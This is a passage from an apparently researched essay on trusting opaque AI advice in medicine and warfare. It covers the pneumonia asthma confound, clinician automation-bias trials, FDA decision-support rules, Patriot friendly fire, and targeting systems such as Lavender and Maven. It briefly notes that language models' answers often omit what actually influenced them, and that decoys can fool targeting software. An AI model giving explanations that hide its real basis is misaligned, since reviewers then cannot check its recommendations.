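Other researchers on the project were training a rule-based system on the same data. It was less accurate, but anyone could read its rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die than other patients. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recalls that the team asked the doctors about this rule. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably real. Asthmatic patients who arrived with pneumonia usually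 went straight into intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients.

Testing the networks on past data couldn't reveal the danger, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 20% of asthmatic patients with pneumonia would die at home and 5% die in intensive care, and that hospitals have always put them all in intensive care. The records show a 5% death rate, so a model trained on them predicts 5%. When researchers test the model on records they held back, its prediction is exactly right, because those patients had intensive care too. But if hospitals trust the prediction and send 1,000 such patients home, 200 of them die instead of 50.

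The model has correctly estimated how often asthmatic patients die under usual care, but the doctor needs to know how often they would die at home. She couldn't work that out even with a million more records from the same hospitals.

The team knew of ways to repair the networks, such as retraining them without asthmatic patients, but dropped the networks because nobody could tell what else needed repair. Caruana and colleagues give the example of pregnancy. If doctors also treat pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, and recommended sending pregnant women home. The project used logistic regression instead. It had learned the same asthma pattern, but the researchers could correct it by changing one number.

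The researchers sensibly inferred that the neural networks must have learned the asthma pattern, although nobody had seen it inside them, because a less accurate system had found it in the same data. Other organisations could copy this method. A hospital with an opaque model can train a readable one on the same records and ask doctors which of its rules look absurd. This won't find patterns that only the more flexible model can learn, but it can expose faults in the data used to train both.

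### Reading and repairing the model

Caruana and colleagues returned to the pneumonia data with a model that people can read but that is more flexible than logistic regression. It adds up a separate score for each fact about the patient, plus scores for some pairs of facts:

risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + g₁(age, cancer) + …

Each f is a curve that a doctor can look at, and each g is a coloured map. The total is in log odds, which converts to a probability of death by

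p = 1 / (1 + e^(−risk score))

A patient with a score of −2.2 has about a 10% risk. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which raises the risk to 23% or more.

The data covered 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died. The readable model had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, an opaque method. Making the model readable therefore did not reduce accuracy on this problem, though the differences were small.

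The new model learned the asthma pattern as well. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns the researchers in the 1990s hadn't noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, but they want someone to investigate before anyone edits the model.

Deleting the asthma score is easier than finding the right one. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes how researchers and a physician removed the asthma effect from this model, so that it predicts an average risk for asthmatic patients. If the doctors are right that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, an average risk is still too low. In the invented example, the prediction would rise from 5% to about 11%, but the risk at home is 20%. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) discusses adding an input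 highly correlated with asthma and retraining the model. If this input captured the treatment patients received, the model could attribute the lower death rate to treatment and learn that asthma itself raises the risk.

People can find a fault in a readable model only if they read the relevant part. Caruana and colleagues also built a model with 4,456 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They could show only the six most important terms for each of three patients. A pattern as dangerous as the asthma rule could go unnoticed in such a model for a long time if it affected few people.

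### What clinicians do with biased advice

The doctors in the pneumonia project had a whole meeting to consider one strange rule, but clinicians usually have to judge a prediction while treating a patient. They are then at risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other evidence should have led them to reject it.

From April 2022 to January 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested how clinicians respond to biased AI predictions. The 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Each participant was meant to judge two patients without AI and six with it. A standard model supplied the predictions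 for three of the six, and a systematically biased model supplied the other three. About half of the participants also saw an explanation of each prediction.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The predictions changed this as follows:

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard predictions | 2.9 points higher |
| Standard predictions with explanations | 4.4 points higher |
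| Biased predictions | 11.3 points lower |
| Biased predictions with explanations | 9.1 points lower |

The explanations helped clinicians regain only about 2 of the 11 points of accuracy they lost to the biased predictions, and even this gain could have been chance. They benefited little even though the explanations explicitly highlighted the biased models' use of irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The experiment was too small to rule out a recovery of up to 7 points, so such explanations may help more than the table suggests. But even a 7-point recovery would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

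A hospital could easily overlook harm of this kind. Suppose its software works normally for 90% of patients but has a bias like this for the 10% who are over 80. If its clinicians respond as those in the experiment did when given explanations, their average accuracy rises by about 3 percentage points (0.9 × 4.4 − 0.1 × 9.1), even though their accuracy for patients over 80 falls by about 9. A retail chain can reasonably offset losses on sunscreen with gains on umbrellas, but better diagnoses for younger patients don't make up for worse ones for older patients.

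Good predictions can help doctors even without an explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of earlier research, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI system's prediction. When they also saw a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the prediction, accuracy was 88.5%, a further gain that was not statistically significant. The neurosurgeons read the scans without AI first, so some of the initial gain might have come from looking at them again.

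Another study in the review compared three kinds of explanation with 118 participants. People reported the most understanding, trust and satisfaction with counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to differ for the model to give a different answer. However, the participants weren't clinicians, and the experiments with demand forecasts showed that feeling satisfied with an explanation is different from catching an error.

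These experiments measured answers about cases, not what happened to patients afterwards. More recent research has used the same approach. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, 50 American physicians watched a video of a simulated patient with chest pain, proposed a management plan and consulted an AI system. Researchers can use this design to test whether advice changes a physician's mind, but because the patient is simulated, they can't test whether the change improves the patient's health.

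### Three departments in one hospital

Radiologists in a real hospital often had the opposite problem: they ignored the advice. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied 40 radiologists in three departments of a large American teaching hospital. Starting in January 2019, the researchers observed them for over 500 hours and documented more than 1,000 diagnoses. Each department had its own AI tool based on neural networks. All three tools had performed well in published tests, and they gave no reasons for their results.

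The radiologists had to form their own judgement before they looked at the tool's result, and in most cases the result differed from their judgement. Only those who diagnosed lung cancer used the results regularly. Their tool circled anything on a CT scan that it classified as a nodule, a small growth that might be cancer. When it circled something they hadn't marked, they zoomed in, changed the contrast, scrolled through neighbouring slices and compared older scans. A shape that continued from slice to slice was probably a blood vessel, while one that stopped abruptly might be a nodule. One doctor checked three unexpected circles this way, rejected one and added the other two to his report.

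The breast radiologists mostly dismissed their tool's marks after a quick look. Each evaluated over 100 patients on a typical day, averaging less than three minutes per case. The tool marked areas it classified as malignant, often in tissue they had already judged to be normal. One radiologist couldn't see why it had marked only some calcium deposits when "they all look identical to me".

In the third department, the tool estimated the age of a child's bones from an X-ray of the hand. Published studies had found that it agreed with radiologists on whether a child's bone age was normal in over 95% of cases. But in daily use, its estimate roughly matched the radiologist's in only about a third of cases. Both figures can be true because two estimates can differ by a year and still both be normal. The radiologists therefore couldn't tell from the 95% figure how often they would have to decide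 between the tool's estimate and their own. They wondered which bones the tool was using and had no way to find out.

Lebovitz and colleagues attribute the lung radiologists' success to "interrogation practices", the work of relating the tool's claim to one's own knowledge. The kind of advice the tool gave probably made this easier. A circle on a scan shows a radiologist where to look for something she may have missed, so she can examine it herself, whereas a bone age of 11 years doesn't direct her to anything. This fits Fok and Weld's argument about answers that people can verify.

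The study shows who used the advice but not whose diagnoses were better. Lebovitz and colleagues acknowledge that, without full information about patients' later health, they can't tell whether ignoring the breast tool helped or harmed anyone. In one case, the tool had not marked an area that worried a radiologist. The patient came back for more images, and a second radiologist judged the area benign. The tool may have been right, but only the patient's health over the following years could show that.

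Eric Topol, a physician-scientist, and Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, want AI systems and radiologists to have clearly separate roles, according to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). "We're stuck between distrust and dependence," Rajpurkar said. If a system handled some of the work alone, a tired radiologist would not have to choose between its judgement and her own. But no radiologist would be there to reject a false finding, so the hospital would need much stronger evidence that the system was accurate for that specific work.

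### Is a tested model like a tested drug?

The philosopher Alex London thinks evidence of this sort should be enough. He argues that medicine often relies on treatments whose mechanism is unknown, so tested accuracy should count for more than explanation. The comparison holds in some respects. A convincing account of why a treatment should work is not evidence that it does, and a patient who recovers has little reason to mind that nobody can explain how the treatment worked.

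His argument doesn't support using the pneumonia networks, because they had passed a much weaker test than a drug must. In a drug trial, doctors give the drug to some patients and not to others, and compare what happens. The networks had only predicted what happened to patients whose treatment was already over. In an equivalent trial, some hospitals would have used the networks to help decide whom to admit, others would not, and researchers would have compared their death rates.

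Such a trial could have exposed the asthma problem without any explanation, but it could also have missed it. Suppose the trial covered 10,000 patients in the hospitals that used the networks, and 200 of them had asthma. Sending those 200 home would raise the deaths among them from 10 to 40. If the networks' predictions prevented 50 deaths among everyone else, the trial would show 20 fewer deaths overall and count as a success. Researchers would discover the 30 extra deaths only if they looked at asthmatic patients separately, and the readable rule gave them a reason to look. Explanations can therefore improve testing, even if accuracy is what ultimately matters.

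Critics of London's comparison reply that a drug trial isn't comparable to testing a model that is then used on new patients. A tablet contains the same compound in every hospital, but a model's inputs depend on how each hospital keeps its records. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a heart rate recorded as 0, which meant that staff hadn't measured it or had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. If another hospital entered a healthy patient's actual rate of 75, the model would receive a value absent from its training data, and its excellent test results wouldn't show how it would respond.

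London could answer that drugs raise a similar difficulty, since a trial in adults may not show what is safe for children, and that the remedy is to test again on the new patients. That seems right, but it makes his position more demanding than it first appears, because a hospital should then trust a tested model only for patients, records and decisions like those in the test. Updates raise the same issue. At the time of the radiology study, American vendors had to get new approval before they changed an approved system, so hospitals were using the software that regulators had assessed. But if hospitals adopt better treatments, an unchanged model's predictions go out of date.

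Durán and the bioethicist Karin Jongsma have applied computational reliabilism to medicine. They hold that a doctor can be justified in believing a reliable opaque system's result even if she can't follow how the system reached it. They don't think this is enough to justify treating the patient accordingly, because somebody still has to work out which action is desirable. In the biopsy example, the system's reliability can justify believing the 3% estimate, but two women with the same estimate can reasonably make different choices.

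Hatherley objects that a system can be more reliable than the doctor overall but less reliable for people with one condition. This objection is harder to answer in medicine than in retail, because a doctor may see only a few patients a year who closely resemble the one she is treating.

*Critical Engagement* (2025) gives a different reason to want transparency. Clinicians who understand how a model arrived at its recommendation can decide whether to keep or change their own judgement, and improve their practice in the process. A doctor who simply defers to the software may treat a patient well without learning anything that helps her treat others.

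The benefit is plausible, but the evidence from clinicians doesn't show that explanations of a model reliably produce it. In the experiment on respiratory failure, clinicians saw what the biased models had relied on and still followed them too often. The lung radiologists engaged critically with a tool that came without explanations, because they had a detailed scan to examine and were willing to spend time on it. A hospital that wants clinicians to engage critically should probably give them better access to evidence about the patient, and enough time to use it, before it pays for more elaborate explanations.

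### The American legal test

In the United States, the law treats some advice software differently if a clinician can check the reasons for what it recommends. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including many kinds of software. A law of December 2016 took certain software that supports clinical decisions out of the legal definition of a device, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. To qualify, the software has to meet four criteria:

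- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as the trace of a heartbeat.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or treatment guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision or gives the professional recommendations.
- It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

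Software that fails the test can still be legal, but it remains a device, and the FDA can require its maker to show that it is safe and effective. The law therefore allows for both kinds of trust in this debate. The safeguard is the clinician when she can assess the software's reasons, and otherwise it is FDA oversight, which can include a review of the evidence that the software works.

The FDA published its current interpretation on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. It replaced a 2022 version that had drawn criticism, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). According to a transcript of the guidance by the consultancy Innolitics, *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the agency recommends that developers identify the inputs and describe in plain language how the software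 works, which data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies. It also recommends that the software show relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected data. The guidance isn't binding, and developers can satisfy the fourth criterion in other ways.

A good track record isn't enough to keep a program outside the FDA's oversight. One of the FDA's examples is a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and provides a summary of its performance. The doctor has enough time and training to assess the studies behind it. The program still fails the fourth criterion because it doesn't adequately disclose its inputs or the main variables behind each recommendation, and the doctor can't tell whether the results apply to her patients.

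Urgency can also lead the FDA to regulate software as a device. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public FDA briefing in March, agency staff explained that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly, because they don't have time to consider other information. The bias can lead them to follow bad advice, or to do nothing because the software didn't prompt them. The FDA therefore treats a program that predicts heart problems over the next 24 hours as a device, but doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for a similar program that predicts them over a longer period. The staff added that predicting something within the next 24 hours doesn't necessarily make a program subject to those requirements.

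All three radiology tools in the hospital study would fail the first criterion, however good their explanations, because they analyse images. A readable pneumonia model that used test results and a doctor's written findings might pass, if the decision to admit a patient left enough time for review. It might pass even with the asthma rule still in it, because the fourth criterion requires that a doctor can review the basis of a recommendation, not that the basis is correct. Catching the error would then depend on the doctor, and the clinicians who saw explanations of biased predictions mostly didn't notice what was wrong. At the March briefing, the FDA said it had no specific recommendations on what kind of usability testing would show that a product meets the fourth criterion, though it may ask a developer for such tests.

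The FDA says a program that uses a language model can also pass if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis for its recommendations. That may be difficult to establish, because these models' answers often omit something that influenced them. A doctor who reads the treatment guideline a model cites may not be reviewing the real basis for its recommendation, but she can still check whether the guideline supports that treatment for her patient.

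## How does the problem change when the advice concerns the use of force?

Suppose an officer's software classifies a lorry parked beside a farm as a missile launcher and recommends a strike, without giving a reason. To her it looks like any other lorry. A mistaken strike would kill farm workers, but if she waits and the software is right, the launcher may fire on a town within minutes. Unlike the doctor with the pneumonia patient, she may have no time to gather more evidence, and an enemy may have arranged the evidence she has to fool her.

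### An opponent who wants the system to fail

Suppose the army tested the software in an area with 1,000 large vehicles, 100 of them launchers. It flagged 90 of the launchers and 18 of the 900 ordinary vehicles, so 83% of its flags were correct. The enemy then hears about the software and builds 200 decoys that fool it nine times out of ten. This adds 180 false flags, and the share that are correct falls to 90 out of 288, or 31%. The software hasn't changed, and the old test results still hold where there are no decoys. Shoppers also change their habits, but unlike the enemy, they aren't trying to make the forecast wrong.

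Paté-Cornell (2025) points out in *Alignment of AI Systems' Risk Attitudes, and Four Real-Life Examples* that an enemy could also hack a military AI system and make it useless, whereas people are difficult to hack.

The army may never find out whether a strike was right. It may have only pictures of a burnt-out wreck in territory it doesn't control, and the people who know what the vehicle was may have reasons to lie. If the target was a man the software had classified as a fighter, there may be no record that shows whether he was one. If the officer decides not to strike and the lorry drives away, she will probably never learn what it was.

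Past cases are also few, and one war may be a poor guide to the next. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) explain in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* that this is dangerous because a machine-learning model in effect fits a curve through its training examples. The curve still gives an answer far from those examples, and that answer can be badly wrong with no indication of uncertainty. Engineers have methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, but Stadelmann and colleagues say that these take expertise to set up and that existing systems often lack them.

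### When the threshold is 99%

If a wrong strike does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, the formula used for the stock order gives an action threshold of 99 / (99 + 1). The officer should therefore strike only if the probability that the target is a real launcher is above 99%. The figure of 99 is an example to show the arithmetic, not a proposed value for lives.

The 31% flag is a long way short of this. For every 90 true flags there are 198 false ones, and she needs 99 true ones for every false one. A check would have to be

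(99 / 1) / (90 / 198) ≈ 218

times as likely to pass when the flag is true as when it is false. The buyer's telephone call to the rival shop was only eight times as likely to pass. If the officer's check passed 90% of true flags, it could pass no more than about one false flag in 242. To be reasonably confident that a check was this strict, the army would have to try it on more than 700 flags that it knew to be false, without passing a single one. It may not have 700 cases in which it knows the truth.

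A recommendation often depends on several claims. Before striking a man in a building, an army needs to know who he is, whether he is inside and who else is there. If the software is right about each of these 95% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated, it is right about all three only 86% of the time. To get all three right 99% of the time, it would need to be right about each one 99.7% of the time. Stadelmann and colleagues give a more extreme example from visual inspection, where a model that is right about 95% of images will make at least one mistake on 78.5% of items that need 30 images each.

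Sometimes waiting is the more dangerous mistake. Soldiers who believe that a missile is coming at them may die if they hold fire, so the confidence they need before firing can be far below 99%. They also have very little time to check whether they are right.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, an American Patriot missile hit a British Tornado jet that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. Patriot is an air-defence system that tracks objects by radar and classifies them by computer. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, describes what the Patriot crew saw.

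The crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming directly towards them. They interrogated the object using identification friend or foe (IFF), which sends a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no answer. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. An Australian Army analysis on The Cove gives three minutes for the whole sequence, from the classification to the destruction of the aircraft.

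The IFF check added much less than it seemed to, because the computer's criteria for a missile already included the lack of an IFF reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault its crew didn't know about, most likely a power failure. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but the Patriot battery hadn't loaded it.

Repeating a check does little to show whether an alarm is real. In an invented example, 999 friendly aircraft and one anti-radiation missile approach a battery during a war. Ten of the aircraft fail to answer IFF, and five of those happen to fly in a way that meets the computer's other criteria. The battery gets six alarms, and one is real. If the crew interrogate all six objects again, none answers, so the chance that an alarm is real remains one in six.

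The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide. The inquiry thought they should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have. Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, made a related point about base rates in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. The coalition controlled the skies, so "almost by definition any aircraft up there was either ours or British". This is a good cross-check that requires no understanding of the software. But the crew's screen showed a missile, not an aircraft, so they would first have had to doubt the symbol.

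A list of the computer's reasons might not have made the crew doubt it. People had written Patriot's criteria, so engineers could have displayed them, which they can't do with a neural network. According to The Cove, the system analysed the object's speed, range, altitude and angle of descent. The crew might have read that the object was descending towards them and didn't answer IFF. Both statements were true, but they also describe an aircraft with a broken transmitter coming in to land.

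Better information about the airspace would probably have helped more. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought the crew would have been more likely to identify the Tornado as friendly if they had understood the wider situation. Waiting would probably have worked too, since the system would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the army had trained its crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had not focused their training on recognising false alarms.

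The crew followed their rules for self-defence. A minister told Parliament that no single cause was to blame and listed several factors, including the failed identification friend or foe (IFF), the broad criteria and the weak rules of engagement (Hansard, 2004). Most of these mistakes happened long before the one minute the crew had to decide.

Within a couple of weeks, a Patriot had also mistaken a US Navy F/A-18 for an enemy missile and shot it down, killing the pilot, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* describes a similar mistake in December 2024, when an American warship shot down an American jet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a missile fired by the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group. Both people on board ejected safely.

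People know a lot about the loss of the Tornado because the victims were allies. The inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses. An army that hits the wrong building in enemy territory will rarely have all of that evidence, so friendly fire is probably over-represented among the mistakes people can study.

Distrusting the computer can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. A rule of following the computer would have saved the airliner, but saving the Tornado required the opposite rule, and neither crew could have known beforehand which to use.

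### Ten seconds to identify an aircraft

Experiments can show how people respond to advice they know may be wrong. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten more aircraft, which were partly hidden, and had either ten or seven seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and the person could keep their first answer or switch. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it was thoroughly tested or still in testing, and whether it was right.

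How often people switched in response to an AI system's advice depended on their knowledge of AI and experience using it. Those with the least background switched about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while more knowledge makes them better at judging when to rely on it.

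Switching isn't necessarily a mistake, however. People identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Suppose someone who is right 53% of the time believes a thoroughly tested adviser is right 90% of the time. When the two disagree, she should think the adviser is 89% likely to be right, and switch. Participants couldn't know that the researchers had made the advice wrong in half of the conditions.

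A better measure is whether switching improved people's answers. Among people who had done badly during practice, those with little background in AI improved their answers in about half of the cases where they switched on an algorithm's advice, while those with a lot did so in nearly 70%. This supports the idea that a background in AI helps, although people who know more about AI may also differ in other ways.

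In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier aircraft, where people could check the advice against a picture guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the trials in which AI advised them, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. Among only the trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for practice scores and background in AI.

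Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to switch if the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested. The description was unrelated to how often the adviser was right, though the cadets' response would have been sensible if it had reflected a good track record.

Kahn and colleagues report that the cadets were no better at accepting correct advice. By their count, both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of all trials with AI advice. But the advice was correct in only about half of those trials, so this would mean that people rejected roughly nine out of ten correct recommendations. More likely, the count includes people whose first answer already agreed with the advice, so they had nothing to change. The result is therefore weak evidence that either group distrusted AI.

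The experiment suggests that future officers can resist bad advice better than other young people, but it doesn't show that their training is the reason. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and those who did were not under fire. The advice was also wrong much more often than it would be from a system that an army had chosen to use. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. Users of a system that has been right for months may therefore be less prepared when it is wrong.

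Automation bias doesn't fully explain the Tornado case either. The Patriot crew had little evidence against the symbol, and the army had taught them to trust it. Kahn and colleagues say more generally that procedures can require soldiers to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. If that happened here, the organisation that wrote the procedures made the error, and a more sceptical operator might simply have been disobeying them.

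### Target recommendations in recent wars

Armed forces now use software that recommends targets for people to approve. In Gaza, the Israeli military used two such systems, Gospel and Lavender, to generate recommendations and search large databases of suspected combatants, according to Kahn and colleagues. Accounts differ on how carefully people reviewed the recommendations. Early reports said operators had only seconds to decide on a strike after Lavender generated a target. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong, citing a December 2024 *Washington Post* article. They say the military's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept.

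The disagreement affects where mistakes would come from. Reviewers who had only seconds might have caught more errors with more time, but a longer review would not have helped much if commanders accepted a low level of confidence. For example, if commanders allowed strikes on anyone the software rated at least 90% likely to be a combatant, up to one person in ten on the list could be a civilian, even if the percentages were accurate. A careful reviewer who applied that rule would approve them all. Neither account establishes how often Lavender identified people correctly.

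The American equivalent is the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and uses computer vision to help identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, a 20-person unit in the 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. In the 2026 US-Israeli war against Iran, American forces reportedly used Maven to give commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days, and struck thousands of targets in a short time.

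Such speed leaves less human attention for each target. If 20 people working 12-hour shifts handle 1,000 targets a day (an invented figure), each target gets about 14 minutes of one person's time. With 2,000 people, it would get 24 hours. Much of the old work was probably copying and sorting that can be dropped without harm, but some of it gave people a chance to notice that a building no longer matched its description in the file.

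One strike during that war hit an elementary school beside a naval base in the Iranian city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon has announced an investigation. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report from June 2026, doesn't say that AI helped choose the target, and it would be wrong to assume that it did.

The same report describes a revision of American targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April without announcing it. The doctrine says that people currently initiate actions, but it envisages future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.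 This is compatible with the doctrine, since the reply describes current practice and the doctrine discusses future systems. However, the Pentagon did not say in its reply how much time the person in the loop has or what that person can check.

Weapons that choose their own targets raise a different problem, because there is no human decision-maker to advise. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) reports that a *New York Times* investigation found that people had directed the drone towards the station and AI had then selected the target, believed to be propane tanks. Investigators recovered a small Nvidia computer from the wreckage, with software that appeared to use visual recognition. The deaths and the computer are well documented, but the claim that AI selected the target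 is an inference from the wreckage and the accounts of Ukrainian commanders and drone experts.

### What a human review has to do

The case for relying on tested systems is that people under fire are slow and make terrible mistakes, as the crew of the Vincennes did. Paté-Cornell imagines an American commander under attack from an enemy whose autonomous drones react instantly. She may lose her forces if she stops to think, but responding at once may end the chance of a truce. An AI system could respond faster, but only she can decide how much military risk a chance of peace is worth.

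Paté-Cornell concludes that commanders must be able to watch such a system and stop it, but she admits that this ability might make the system vulnerable and ineffective.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect the victims of war, holds that people must keep control over decisions to use force, and many governments want binding rules to ensure this. Their position applies even if machines make fewer mistakes than people. Stadelmann and colleagues, for instance, want to preserve people's capacity for mercy, which a system that identified every target correctly could still lack.

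But a person's presence does not guarantee control. Stadelmann and colleagues draw on research on "meaningful human control", which requires the whole arrangement to respond to human reasons, not just a formal veto. Suppose 90% of a system's recommendations are right, and a rushed reviewer with no other information approves 98% of the right ones and 90% of the wrong ones. Of the recommendations she approves, 90.7% are right. Her review has barely improved their accuracy, even though the army can truthfully say that a person approved every strike.

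I think the critics of rushed review are right about this, but that doesn't mean the army should remove the reviewer. If she had 20 minutes and a live picture of the farm, she might approve 95% of the right recommendations and only 10% of the wrong ones. The share of approved strikes that were right would rise to 98.8%, a big improvement but still below the 99% in the example. The radiologists who made good use of an opaque tool also had a scan and time to examine it. The case for faster systems is strongest when there is no time for such a review, as with an incoming missile, and weakest when the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow.

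### The American directive

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is a Department of Defense directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, last updated in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires rigorous verification of hardware and software. According to an official summary from the department, now called the Department of War, anyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons must do so with appropriate care.

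The directive doesn't require a person to approve each target, and the word "appropriate" lets the department decide how much judgement a situation calls for. It applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and excludes systems that are not weapons, so a program that only recommends targets presumably falls outside it unless the program is part of a weapon system. The rules might then not cover the opaque advice the officer receives about the lorry, even though her decision depends on it.

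The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons may also change soon, if it hasn't already. A presidential memorandum of early June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the Bloomberg report. That period ended in September.

Congress may go further than the directive. A Senate defence bill would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate levels of human judgement, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that June. The ban would cover advice as well as weapons. The bill would also write some of the directive's testing rules into law. But it doesn't define human judgement, so the rushed reviewer in the example might meet the requirement.

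### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. At a conference that ended on 21 November 2026, they agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument, but they did not agree to make it legally binding. A group of government experts will recommend whether it should be, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

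Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Decisions under the convention need consensus, so a single country can block them. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. It pointed out that the month before, in a General Assembly committee, 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument.

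The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that directly target people or behave unpredictably, and to restrict the rest. Under a ban on unpredictable weapons, an army that can't explain how a system works would need another way to show that it knows what the system will do. Testing might show this, but only for conditions like those in the tests, and an enemy has good reason to change those conditions.

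These proposals cover weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. If an AI system recommends a target and an officer decides to fire, the weapon is not autonomous by the ICRC's definition, even if she knows little about the target. The experts' draft of May 2025 partly addresses her side of the problem. Kahn and colleagues quote a passage that tells states to take measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". A separate political declaration, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, says that states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits. The officer may understand those limits and still have no way to find out what is in the lorry.

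## What can an organisation do when it cannot get reasons?

The buyer can't find out how the software arrived at 5,000, just as the officer can't find out what is in the lorry. But she doesn't need to understand the software to test the forecast on a small scale or compare it with a second system's forecast. The chain can also decide in advance when the software should not give a forecast and who has the power to challenge one.

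### Stocking a few shops first

Suppose the chain has 20 shops, which together sell 250 units in an ordinary week and would sell 1,250 in a surge. Instead of ordering 4,000 extra units for a four-week month, the buyer stocks four shops for a surge and watches their sales for a week. Those four would sell about 50 units in an ordinary week and 250 in a surge, so she could hardly mistake one for the other. They need the extra stock because a shop with its normal 12 or 13 units would sell out either way.

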